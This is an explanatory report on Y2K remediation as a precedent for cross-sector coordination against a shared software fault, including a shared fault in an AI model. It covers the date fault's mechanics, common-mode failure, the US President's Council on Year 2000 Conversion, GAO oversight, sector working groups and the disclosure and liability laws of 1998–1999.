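# Y2K remediation as a precedent for cross-sector coordination against a shared software failure

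## The two-digit year fault and why it threatened every sector at once

The Y2K problem was a fault in software that stored years as two digits, so that a program reading "00" could treat the year 2000 as 1900. It affected business computers and the processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, in every industry worldwide. Remediation meant finding the systems with the fault, repairing or replacing them, and testing the result. Governments and companies did most of that work between about 1996 and 1 January 2000. Otherwise unrelated firms and agencies had to deal with the same defect in the same few years, which makes the episode a precedent for any software fault that many organisations share, including a fault in an AI model on which many services depend. Organisations preparing for Y2K also knew the date in advance, which may not be true of an AI failure.

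Storing years as two digits was reasonable at first because it saved money. In the early 1960s, memory for an IBM 7094 cost around $1 per byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), and a punched card held only 80 characters. By 1999 a dollar bought about a million bytes. The practice persisted because new programs had to exchange data with old ones, and the old ones lasted far longer than their writers expected. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs and had been proud of the space he saved. Martyn Thomas repeats the story in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting for several years in the 1990s, so he knew the work firsthand but also had a commercial interest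 in it.

### What "00" did to a calculation

*Prompt Actions Needed to Meet the Year 2000 Deadline*, a 1998 audit of the US House of Representatives' computers by the House's Inspector General, gives the example of a pension program that calculates a person's age at retirement by subtracting the two-digit birth year from the two-digit current year. For someone born in 1942 who retires in 1997, the program correctly computes 97 − 42 = 55. If the same person retires in 2000, it computes 00 − 42 = −42 instead of 58.

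Loan calculations failed in the same way. A loan that runs from July 1998 to July 2005 lasts seven years, but with two-digit years the subtraction is 05 − 98, which gives −93. A program that drops the minus sign charges interest for 93 years. On $1,000 at 5% simple interest, the charge is $4,650 instead of $350.

*Getting Federal Computers Ready for 2000*, a 1997 report by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), described other operations that would break. Programs compared dates to decide which application had arrived first or whether an entitlement had expired, and a record from "00" sorted ahead of one from "99". Some programs used the year as a position in a table, with the figures for 1997 in the 97th place, but the table had no place 0. Other dates could cause errors too. The year 2000 was a leap year because it is divisible by 400, but programmers who knew only that century years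 skip the leap day left it out. Others had used "99" to mark the last record in a file, which would cause problems in 1999 at the latest.

OMB expected an unrepaired system to reject valid entries, compute wrong results, or not run at all. When a system stops running, its operators know where to look, but wrong results could go unnoticed for months. From January 2000, a laboratory system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from prenatal tests. Women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further testing. According to Thomas, nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected births.

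Nunno (1999) warned in *Year 2000 Problem*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, that an unrepaired system could also pass flawed data to a repaired one and corrupt it. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), told federal agencies in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) to build "bridges" and "filters", programs that convert dates in the wrong format as they arrive from outside. A bank that had finished its own repairs therefore still depended on repairs at every firm that sent it records, which it could not make itself.

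### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is the failure of many systems from one shared cause, so backups with the same fault give no protection. Designers install duplicates on the assumption, usually unstated, that each one will fail independently. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains why this assumption suits mechanical parts better than programs. Identical pumps seldom break at the same moment, but identical copies of a program given identical inputs behave the same way, errors included. An Ariane 5 rocket was lost after both of its navigation units, which ran the same software, shut down because a number grew too large for the program to handle.

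A shared cause of failure can greatly increase the chance of losing both a main system and its backup. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing, and the service stops only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that strikes both. Reliability engineers call that fraction beta (β), as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. In the simplest model, described in the US nuclear regulator's risk handbook, a shared cause always disables the whole group. The chance of losing both to the shared cause is therefore 0.1 × 1%, or 0.1%. Each system also has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, which adds 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is roughly 0.11%, about eleven times the figure for independent systems. If *p* is the chance that one system fails,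 the chance of losing both is about β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance of losing two systems | Chance of losing three systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| One tenth | 0.108% | 0.100% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Adding a third system improves reliability a hundredfold when failures are independent, but barely improves it once a tenth of failures have a common cause.

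The date fault belongs near the bottom row. Code either had the fault or did not, unlike a worn bearing, which fails at random, and people were uncertain only because they did not know which code had it. If the main system had the fault, a backup running the same code had it too, and both reached midnight at the same time. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IY2KCC), the small body that linked national Y2K coordinators, wrote that "redundancy is no help here" in a 1999 warning about industrial controllers that Thomas quotes.

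On 31 December 1996, a date error in the controllers at an aluminium plant shut the plant down and damaged its equipment. The controllers calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On the 366th day of that leap year, the result was 0, which the program could not handle. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but staff there heard the news in time to override the controllers by hand, saving millions of dollars. The fault involved leap years rather than two-digit years, but it shows how plants that share software can share a fault. The first plant's warning protected the second, whereas a duplicate controller would have had the same fault.

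A backup from a different supplier would have been only somewhat safer. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reviewed experiments in which separate programmers wrote software to the same requirements, and the programs failed together more often than would be expected by chance. In one experiment, eight of 27 programmers mishandled the same awkward case, three points lying on a straight line, though they made quite different mistakes. Shared failures were probably more common with dates, because programmers everywhere had deliberately adopted the two-digit year.

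Planners also feared cascades, in which one failure causes the next. The OECD's draft report *The Year 2000* (1998) gave the examples of a power cut that stops telephones and computers, and a water failure that stops the cooling of computers. A cascade needs a path from one system to another, but the date fault could break a hospital and its electricity supplier independently on the same night, because both had the same fault. Organisations also had to make their repairs at the same time, which OMB warned as early as 1997 could strain the supply of experts.

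### The repairs and their weaknesses

Programmers had several ways to repair a system, and the pension example shows how they differ.

The most thorough fix was to expand the year field to four digits, so that the program computes 2000 − 1942 = 58 and the century is unambiguous. Both Thomas and the House auditors preferred it for the long term, but it was expensive. Every program, file and database that held the date had to change, and so did the systems of every partner that exchanged those records, unless someone built a bridge to convert between the old and new formats.

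Windowing left the stored data alone and added a rule for guessing the century from a pivot year that the programmer chose. With a pivot of 1950, the example given by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, the program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. That fixes "00" but turns the pensioner's birth year, "42", into 2042, so the age is still −42. A pivot of 1920 gives the correct age, 58. But a firm using 1920 and a firm using 1950 would read "35" a century apart, so whole supply chains had to agree on a pivot. Windowing was cheaper and easier to test than expansion, but it was temporary, because a program with a 1920 pivot reads 2020 as 1920. Thomas said in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems were still approaching the end of their window.

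Another fix was to set the computer's clock back 28 years. Weekdays and leap years together repeat every 28 years, so a computer set to 1972 has the right calendar for 2000. The program subtracts 28 from every year it reads and adds 28 to every year it outputs. The pensioner's age becomes 72 − 14 = 58, which is correct. If a programmer misses an input or output routine, however, some dates will be wrong by 28 years, and a birth year before 1928 drops below "00". The House auditors classed the method as an interim contingency measure.

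Many organisations chose to replace their systems altogether. In the House, managers chose replacement for 27 of 33 projects. Suppliers and consultants tended to recommend replacement, and Thomas says it was more profitable for them. Buyers then added new features, the projects ran late, as is common with software, and the fixed deadline left less time for testing.

Testing was the largest part of the job. GAO thought it might take more than half of an agency's Y2K resources, partly because repairs introduce new errors. It also estimated that formal testing catches 80 to 90 percent of software errors, so the rest would appear in live use. No single tool could do the work because more than 500 programming languages were in use.

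### Why nobody could say where the fault lay

Programmers had to find the dates before they could make any of these repairs. In business software, which ran payrolls, accounts, benefits and stock control, that meant reading the source code, the form of a program that people can read and edit. Often nobody had the right version. Thomas once addressed 60 departmental IT directors from one large British group and found that none felt confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Staff had made changes in private copies, written nothing down and left. Many US government systems were 20 to 25 years old, and GAO found them poorly documented and often written in obsolete languages.

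Embedded systems, the processors built into equipment, were harder still. While failures in business software would make an organisation lose control of its money and records, embedded systems could hurt people if they failed, because they ran water and power controls, medical devices and fire alarms. Only a small share of them had the fault, but no one could tell which by looking. Manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing what machines they would end up in, and a circuit board might carry 20 to 50 of them from various makers. The Senate committee noted that a vendor might use a different mix of chips in two devices with the same name, model number and year. Finding no fault in one pump therefore did not show that the pump beside it was safe. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

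Some owners tested their systems by moving the clocks forward. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Such a test is convincing, but it covers only one site. In February 1999, with ten months left, the Senate committee still could not determine how extensive the disruption would be.

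### From the first warnings to the rollover

Awareness spread slowly from technical staff to the people who controlled budgets. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had completed a full audit.

- 1989: The Social Security Administration, which pays US public pensions, starts work on its own systems.
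- 1995: OMB forms a working group of federal agencies, with a Social Security official in the chair.
- April 1996: A House subcommittee holds the first congressional hearing on the problem, according to Nunno.
- 1996 to 1997: Britain sets up Taskforce 2000 to raise awareness among companies, and after the 1997 election a better-funded government agency, Action 2000.
- February 1997: OMB gives federal agencies common milestones, with repairs to the code due by December 1998.
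- February 1998: President Clinton creates the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (the Council), which John Koskinen chairs.
- April 1998: The Senate votes to establish its special committee on the problem, under Senator Robert Bennett.
- December 1998: Representatives of more than 120 countries meet at the United Nations.
- January 1999: The Council publishes its first summary of reports from its sector working groups, each of which brings together the trade associations of one industry.
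- February 1999: The IY2KCC begins work under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank.
- 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000: The rollover takes place, while the Information Coordination Center (ICC) in the United States gathers status reports from every sector.

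## Setting up a national coordinator: the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion

By 1997 the US government had an interagency working group and common milestones for Y2K, but no official was responsible for the whole effort, and departments moved at very different speeds. The Federal Highway Administration learned of the fault in the late 1980s and began repairs, while the rest of the Department of Transportation did nothing. In February 1997 the department's acting chief information officer admitted having first heard of the problem in August 1996. GAO reported that 12 of the 24 largest departments and agencies had still not finished assessing their systems by the end of August 1997. Those 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

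In July 1997 the leading Republicans and Democrats on two House subcommittees asked President Clinton to appoint a senior official as national coordinator and to explain the problem to the public himself. Clinton took nearly seven months to make the appointment, signing Executive Order 13073 on 4 February 1998. John Koskinen started work as the Council's chair on 9 March, less than 22 months before the rollover. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998) called this a belated step in the right direction.

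### What the order gave and what it withheld

The order, published as the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), made the chair an Assistant to the President, a senior White House rank, and gave each executive department one seat on the Council. The chair could add other agencies. Agency heads had to treat Y2K as their highest priority and, within the law, supply whatever information, help and staff the chair requested. Their representatives on the Council needed the authority to commit their agency's resources. The chair and the director of OMB had to report jointly to the President on each agency's progress at least once a quarter.

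The order did not give the Council a budget or a workforce, so Koskinen had to borrow people from the agencies. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000) reports that even the ICC had only a core staff of its own and filled its other posts during the rollover with officials on loan. The chair could not penalise an agency that fell behind, but he could tell the President, who could press the agency's head. The order created no duty enforceable in court. The Council was also temporary. *President's Y2K council disbands* (Nextgov, 2000) reported that it stayed open to watch for trouble on 29 February 2000 and closed at the end of March.

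The chair had the most authority over federal agencies and the least over private companies. He could "oversee" federal agencies and provide "policy coordination" with state, local and tribal governments. For private companies, he could only "promote appropriate Federal roles", and agencies were to "cooperate" with the operators of banks, telephones, hospitals, transport and power stations. The order did not let him make companies inspect their systems, repair them or report their progress to the government. An executive order directs the executive branch, so compelling companies would have required a new law or the powers that regulators already had.

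Koskinen therefore asked the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and other independent regulators to join the Council, although they usually resist direction from the White House. All of them agreed, so the Council included agencies with legal power over companies, a power the chair himself lacked.

### How Koskinen used the position

Koskinen already knew how the agencies worked because he had been OMB's deputy director for management from 1994 to 1997 and had coordinated them through the government shutdowns of 1995. Before that he had spent 21 years managing private-sector crises, including restructuring large, troubled companies, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen vs. Y2K* (1998). His vice chair, Sally Katzen, had led the federal Y2K effort from OMB, as Washington Technology's *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry* (1998)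 noted.

He described his method two decades later in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. He told each agency head in person that they could send anyone to the Council who knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters. He told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the fault. They only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting, and the people responsible would want to have progress to show.

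He also used embarrassment. With the National Governors Association, he invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting. Governors would find out who their coordinators were, and any who had none would quickly appoint one so that theirs wouldn't be the only state without one.

By July 1998 Koskinen had met the heads of 43 federal agencies and begun attending the monthly management meetings of those furthest behind. In his *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998), he told reporters that he brought no great new insights to these meetings. His main concern was that agencies put Y2K before all other computer work, including work Congress had ordered. The tax service persuaded Congress to delay parts of a reform law that would have needed substantial programming. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran the Medicare health insurance scheme, postponed changes required by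 the Balanced Budget Act, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put off upgrades. An agency's own technical staff could hardly have got a law delayed, so the chair's rank and access mattered.

### Repairing the federal systems

Agencies took their method from guides that GAO published from 1997 onwards. The first guide divided the work into five phases:

- Awareness: explain the problem to senior managers, win their support and appoint a Y2K manager.
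- Assessment: list every system, find out which ones have the fault, and rank them.
- Renovation: repair, replace or retire the systems chosen.
- Validation: test the new and repaired systems, alone and together.
- Implementation: put them into live use.

Assessment was difficult because agencies did not know what systems they had. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. The inventory had to record each system's owner, programming language and links to other systems, and whether its source code still existed.

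The agency then ranked its systems. Mission-critical systems, whose failure would stop an organisation from doing its essential work, had to be ready. Systems that supported important functions should be ready, and marginal ones could wait. Within that scheme, agencies were to weigh how badly a failure would hurt their work and how soon it would come, since a program that calculates future dates fails before 2000. Managers outside the computer department had to take part in the ranking, because programmers could say whether a payment system had the fault but not how a month without it would affect the agency's work.

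Programmers validated their work in stages, testing one module, then linked modules, then a whole system, and finally the system with live data. End-to-end tests followed, which crossed the boundaries between organisations. Koskinen gave the example of a Social Security claim, which a full test would follow from registration at an office through processing, the writing of a cheque, its deposit and its clearance by a bank. The Department of Defense traced how information flowed through each main mission to find every system the mission depended on, then included those systems in its tests.

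OMB tracked the work through quarterly reports, which the 24 largest departments and agencies submitted from May 1997. It sorted the agencies into three tiers. Tier one agencies had shown too little evidence of progress, tier two agencies were progressing but still caused concern, and tier three agencies were on course. In mid-1998 six were in tier one, including Defense, Transportation, and Health and Human Services, which ran some of the government's largest and most complicated systems. From June 1998 OMB required monthly reports from the first two tiers. It had also brought its deadlines forward, requiring agencies to finish renovation by September 1998, validation by January 1999 and implementation by the end of March 1999. That left nine months for further testing and late repairs.

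The reports give this picture of mission-critical systems:

| Date | Compliant systems | Average gain per quarter since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | |
| May 1998 | 40% (2,914 of 7,336) | about 5 points |
| August 1998 | 50% (3,692 of 7,343) | about 10 points |
| February 1999 | 79% | about 15 points |
| May 1999 | 93% | about 14 points |
| December 1999 | 99.9% (6,167 of 6,175) | about 3 points |

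In October 1998 the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight projected that, at the agencies' current rate, only 66% of systems would be compliant by March 1999. OMB put the figure at 93% in its report for the following quarter, well above the projection, but some systems had still missed the March deadline. The eight systems still unfinished in December, six at Defense and two at Justice, were mainly administrative, according to OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999).

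Some of the rise may not reflect repairs, because the number of mission-critical systems fell by 1,168 between August 1998 and December 1999. In August 1998 agencies had planned to retire only 91. They must have retired more than planned, merged some, or moved some into a less important class. Retiring an obsolete system is a legitimate way to remove the fault, but reclassifying a faulty system raises the percentage without fixing anything.

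### GAO's criticism and Koskinen's reply

In a draft report in March 1998 and the final version in April, GAO praised the appointment of a coordinator but wanted the Council to demand more and its chair to give orders. GAO said that agencies had spent too long on the first two phases, so some would run out of time, and that the government should decide at once which systems had to work. Route Fifty's *GAO: 2000 czar must be stricter with agencies* reported that GAO also feared OMB's new March 1999 deadline might draw attention away from the most important systems, because it applied to all mission-critical systems alike.

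The auditors also doubted the figures. OMB based its assessments mainly on agencies' own reports, and it had never told agencies exactly what each phase required. Joel Willemssen, who directed GAO's work on civilian agencies' computers, said that his staff found "varying interpretations of each phase" when they visited agencies. One agency might therefore have reported a system as "renovated" after doing less work than another agency would have required.

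Koskinen answered the draft in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *OMB responds to Year 2000 criticism* (1998). Where GAO wanted the Council to direct or require something, he preferred to choose case by case among asking questions, giving specific orders and spreading good practice. He did not want the Council to run the repairs, and he wrote that large agencies should have a bigger role, such as by having Treasury or the Federal Reserve coordinate outreach to financial institutions. He agreed that the time would come to rank mission-critical systems against one another, but said it was too early and that agencies should work on all of them.

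Each position carried a risk. If agencies had run out of time, Koskinen's approach could have left them with finished payroll systems and broken benefit systems. An early ranking might have led agencies to think they could safely neglect the systems ranked low. Agencies finished almost everything and never had to choose between systems, so the outcome does not show which position was right.

The administration adopted much of what GAO recommended. GAO's record lists 11 recommendations to the chair and marks all of them as implemented, though some were implemented only loosely. For example, the Council never wrote the personnel strategy that GAO wanted, but it set up a working group on staffing, and the government changed its hiring rules. In April 1998, OMB told agencies to report their phases in line with GAO's guide. It also asked for a contingency plan for every core function, meaning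 a prepared way to keep a service running when its software fails.

Government-wide priorities took longest to set. In March 1999, eleven months after GAO's final report, OMB named 42 high-impact programmes, such as Medicare and food stamps, and later added the national crime database as a 43rd. Each programme's lead agency had to identify every partner that helped deliver it, bring the partners together and help any that lacked an adequate plan. Officials now counted a programme as ready only when the whole chain of partners had passed its test.

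### Independent checks and report cards

Agencies also had to have someone outside the project check their work, usually an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or a contractor. At Defense, the inspector general and the military's auditors produced more than 200 reports on Y2K. One report, in June 1998, examined whether the department's process for certifying systems could ensure that they would work after 1999, and was highly critical of the department's repairs. Defense later called auditing a major factor in its success, and the head of the Health Care Financing Administration credited checks at contractors' sites with uncovering problems.

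Congress added a cruder check. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee on government management, gave each agency a letter grade and announced the grades at news conferences. The government as a whole got an F in June 1998 and a D in September. The Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services failed both times, while eight agencies earned a B or better in September. Horn's staff based the grades on the agencies' own quarterly reports and on follow-up work by the staff and GAO, so the grades were only partly independent of the agencies. The Democratic staff did not take part in the grading. But the grades were easy for the public to understand and for newspapers to report. The Department of Energy later said that the report cards got its senior managers' attention and motivated performance.

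### Money and staff

OMB's estimate of the federal government's Y2K costs rose from $2.3 billion in 1997 to $5.4 billion in August 1998, although the agencies' own figures that quarter totaled $6.3 billion. By December 1999, OMB's estimate had reached $8.38 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2000.

Congress agreed that the work needed money but argued about how to provide it. In 1998 the House removed emergency Y2K funds from two spending bills because members disagreed over whether to match them with cuts elsewhere. Koskinen warned in July that agencies could miss their deadlines if they did not know by 1 October how much they would have. Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency funds that October, about 40% of the eventual cost. OMB reviewed each agency's request, and Congress then had 15 days to consider it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*,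 lawmakers did not give agencies more freedom to move money within their ordinary budgets. The fund was therefore valuable for faults that agencies found after they had set their budgets.

Agencies also had to keep programmers who could earn more elsewhere. Retired federal staff who returned to work normally lost part of their salary or military pension, but the government's personnel office waived that penalty for Y2K work. Agencies could pay up to 10% extra to a group of staff who seemed likely to leave, or up to 25% with the office's approval. They could also lift the usual limits on overtime pay in emergencies that threatened life or property, and exclude people in critical Y2K posts from early-retirement schemes. The Treasury said the incentives largely solved the tax service's staffing problem. OMB gave some of the credit to new software tools that partly automated the repairs and,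 in its view, removed the fear of a programmer shortage.

### Which levers did the work

Rank, publicity, money and deadlines all acted on the same agencies in the same two years, so their effects are hard to separate. The dates in the table help a little. The rate of progress doubled between May and August 1998, before Congress approved the emergency money, so the money cannot have started the acceleration. By then Koskinen had arrived, OMB had begun demanding monthly reports, and Horn had just given an F. But agencies counted a system as compliant only after repairing and testing it, so some of the systems they finished that summer must have been in repair since 1997. A March 1999 deadline would also have concentrated completions in the months before it anyway.

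The better evidence comes from agencies that recovered from a bad start. In January 1998 GAO found that the FAA had no central Y2K management, no complete inventory and no schedule. The agency then set up a strong programme office, Koskinen met its head every month, and by September 1999 the auditors judged its progress excellent. The Department of Defense dated its turning point to August 1998, when the Secretary ordered commanders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness. In both cases the work sped up after the person at the top took charge.

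Money mattered more at the end. The Treasury said it could not have made some of its critical processes compliant without the emergency funds and the ability to reallocate its own resources. Koskinen called the emergency fund a great help over the last 15 months.

These accounts all come from people explaining their own success, which weakens them as evidence. GAO asked 24 departments and agencies for their lessons, received formal ones from nine, and did not check whether they were valid. GAO was also reviewing an effort that had followed much of GAO's own advice. Every comparable agency faced the pressure, so there is no case without it to compare against.

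The closest comparison is the Social Security Administration, which started Y2K work in 1989 with no coordinator, report card or emergency fund. Koskinen explained that its staff made long-range calculations and so ran into the year 2000 early. Seeing its own software fail was enough to make the agency act. Most other agencies had no such warning from their own systems, and for them the urgency came from the Council and Congress.

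It seems most likely that attention from agency heads, kept up by regular published comparisons, got the slow agencies moving, and that money let them finish. The fixed date strengthened both. No one could ask for an extension, and Congress was willing to postpone its own laws to protect the work.

The same pressure was less effective outside the federal government. In December 1999, when 99.9% of mission-critical systems were compliant, only 30 of the 43 high-impact programmes had passed their end-to-end tests. States ran ten of the other 13, and three were waiting for partners that included states, foreign governments and private companies. Koskinen could sit in on a federal agency's monthly meeting and report its head to the President, but outside the federal government he had to rely on persuasion.

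## Getting companies to share what they knew: sector working groups and disclosure law

Koskinen could not order private companies to report on their repairs, and the Council had too few staff to ask them one by one, since the electricity industry alone had about 3,200 utilities. The Council worked through the trade associations that companies already belonged to. It set up more than 25 sector working groups, which reached over 250 organisations. A federal agency that already dealt with the industry led each group. For example, the Department of Energy led the group for electricity and the Department of Agriculture led the one for food. GAO had recommended this sector-by-sector approach in April 1998.

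The Council asked a lead agency how its sector was doing, the agency asked the associations, and the associations surveyed their members. The answers reached the Council as totals and averages, and it published quarterly summaries of them from January 1999. In early 1999 the administration added a Senior Advisors Group of chief executives and association heads representing 24 sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

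Companies could also use the chain to share technical findings. If one hospital had tested a model of pump, others could skip the test as long as their pumps contained the same chips. In September 1998 two federal departments opened a clearinghouse for findings on biomedical equipment. A British military health agency shared its checks on medical devices with the Scottish health service and the Canadian military, and estimated that it saved £250,000.

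### Electric power

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion began its national campaign with electricity on 28 July 1998, according to a list of its press releases. Almost every other sector depended on electricity. Utilities also had an unusual reason to cooperate on repairs, because a disturbance at one can spread to its neighbours within moments. Each of North America's three main grids works like a single machine, whose operators must constantly match the power generated to the power used. Automatic circuit breakers and relays limit the damage from a disturbance, but operators usually monitored and controlled them through central computer systems, and virtually all of those systems contained processors that might have the date fault.

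The Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to run the assessment, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1999) reported, rather than surveying the utilities itself. NERC was a voluntary non-profit body that set operating standards for the grids, and its ten regional councils covered nearly every organisation that supplied bulk power. It already knew the people who ran the system, and they had reason to answer its questions. NERC reported to the department each quarter.

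The second report, in January 1999, drew on a survey from the previous November in which about 98% of the industry's organisations took part. On average they had completed 44% of their repairs and testing, and only about half expected to meet the industry's target of June 1999. Among bulk power suppliers, 16% did not expect to be ready until the last three months of the year. NERC still predicted little effect on customers. Its tests so far had found faults such as wrong dates in logs and on displays, but nothing that would cause a blackout, according to ESJ's *NERC Report Says Power Grid Safe from Y2K* (1999).

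These averages measure how much of the work utilities had done, not how many utilities had finished. If every utility had been 44% of the way through, the average would have been 44% and none would have finished. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem misread the 44% average when it wrote that 56% of utilities had yet to complete repairs and testing, apparently by subtracting 44 from 100.

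At a February 1999 meeting, GAO auditors suggested two changes to Department of Energy officials. The first was to get late utilities to finish sooner, for example by moving up planned shutdowns when they could make repairs. The second was to encourage state regulators to make each utility publish its progress, expected finishing date, worst-case scenario and a version of its contingency plan. An official agreed in general, but said the department probably would not press utilities that had little work left, and would discuss disclosure with the states.

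NERC decided to watch the slowest utilities more closely, and its regional councils planned drills to check that staff and equipment were ready for the rollover. NERC and the councils also reviewed utilities' contingency plans, according to a notice posted by NRAO, the US radio astronomy observatory. Utilities arranged to have extra staff available over the holiday weekend. NERC's last comprehensive report covered the second quarter of 1999, but NERC kept sending the department updates on unresolved problems. By November, Koskinen was telling Congress that the grids "will make a successful transition" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

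Such assurances were less useful to a customer who needed to know about a particular utility. A Bank of America manager quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* said that some branches were served by utilities that had not answered the bank's questions about Y2K. The bank had provided backup generators for critical systems at 5,000 branches. Kmart's energy manager worried about stores in rural areas, where small utilities might lack the resources to make repairs.

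### Why companies kept quiet

Companies had several reasons not to discuss their repairs, but Congress was most concerned about their fear of lawsuits. Customers could sue a supplier for saying its product was ready if the product then failed, and they could use a supplier's admission that its product had the fault as evidence against it. In Britain too, much of the early legal advice was to say nothing, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

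Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, was another deterrent. Rival companies that pooled their test results, or agreed on how to deal with a supplier's faulty product, might have to prove that they had not agreed on anything else. A company that admitted it was late might also lose customers to a rival that had kept quiet. After the rollover, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concluded that the full extent of the failures might never be known because companies gained nothing by reporting them.

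Publicly traded companies already had to tell investors about serious risks, but at first they disclosed little about Y2K. A U.S. Senate report called the level of disclosure in March 1998 "disappointingly low". Some companies left Y2K out on the grounds that it posed no material threat to their business. By the third quarter many more mentioned it, though often in little detail.

### What the Disclosure Act protected

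On 14 July 1998, President Clinton announced a "good Samaritan" bill to encourage information sharing. Burton's *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act* reports that OMB and Koskinen sent the bill to Congress on 27 July and that Clinton signed it on 19 October. In the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), the US Congress found that worry about liability was impeding the exchange of information. The Act created two levels of protection.

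The lower level of protection covered any "year 2000 statement", meaning almost any communication about whether a system would handle the date, how its owner planned to repair it, or what tests had found. Anyone who sued over a false statement had to show that it was material and that the speaker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. They had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually require. The protection applied retroactively from 14 July, the day of Clinton's announcement, and ran for three years.

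The higher level of protection covered a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", a written statement with that label that a company issued about its own systems or products. In most private lawsuits, the other side could not use the document to prove that its contents were true, so a company could warn customers about a fault without giving them a written admission. A judge could lift the protection if the company had acted in bad faith, and a customer could still cite the document to argue that the company was about to break a contract.

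Congress also protected people who passed on someone else's statement, as long as they either named its source or said they had not checked it. This mattered to the trade associations, which could not verify everything their members told them.

Other parts of the Act dealt with antitrust law and the government's own requests:

- Competitors could cooperate to fix or avoid Y2K failures, and exchange information for that purpose, until July 2001. They still could not fix prices, divide up a market or boycott anyone.
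- A federal agency could label a survey a "special year 2000 data gathering request". Without the respondent's consent, the agency could not release the answers to anyone, even under the Freedom of Information Act, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit.
- The Council's working groups did not have to follow the usual federal rules for advisory committees. Their members had to be federal employees, who would hold discussions with outside organisations. The Council had to announce meetings in advance and publish who attended.

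The exclusions were mainly meant to protect people who relied on a company's statements. Regulators could still enforce their rules, investors could still sue over statements in securities filings, and consumers could still sue over claims in advertisements aimed at them. A firm selling Y2K repairs lost the protection for its sales claims unless it warned buyers that the Act might reduce their legal rights. The Act did not affect most contract rights, and a Y2K statement did not normally change a contract or warranty.

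The Act did not require anyone to disclose anything, as FindLaw's *Year 2000* pointed out. It made disclosure safer, but a company that feared losing customers still had a reason to keep quiet. Agencies could get franker answers by promising to keep survey responses confidential, but they then could not name the companies that were behind.

The evidence that the Act worked is mixed. Nearly every utility answered NERC's survey the month after Clinton signed the Act, but NERC had standing in the industry and might have got answers anyway. Medical device makers were less forthcoming. In January 1998 a federal group had written to more than 16,000 manufacturers of medical and scientific products, including over 1,900 whose equipment contained computer components. Many of those 1,900 had still not provided information in April 1999, six months after the Act became law. Britain tried a voluntary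 alternative called Pledge 2000, in which organisations promised to cooperate on Y2K rather than sue. More than 6,500 signed, and small companies in particular found it a helpful way to start talking to their suppliers and customers.

### What the Y2K Act changed about lawsuits

The Disclosure Act covered what companies said about Y2K, but it did little to limit their liability if their products failed. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* predicted that manufacturers would take that question to the next Congress. The US Congress responded with the *Y2K Act* (1999), which Clinton signed on 20 July. Lawmakers had found that fear of legal costs was keeping technical experts away from repair projects. They also expected many weak lawsuits, which would divert money and staff from repairs.

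The Act gave suppliers time to fix a problem before most lawsuits could begin. A customer first had to send a written notice describing the defect, the loss and the remedy it wanted. The supplier had 30 days to answer. If it proposed a repair or offered to negotiate, it got another 60 days, so a customer might wait 90 days before suing.

The Act also reduced what a supplier might have to pay if several companies had contributed to a failure. Under joint liability, a customer who lost $1 million could collect all of it from one company that was 20% responsible, which made rich companies attractive targets. Under the new rule, that company would generally owe $200,000. It could owe more if another defendant could not pay, and it could owe the whole sum if it had committed fraud or meant to cause harm. The new rule did not apply to claims for breach of contract.

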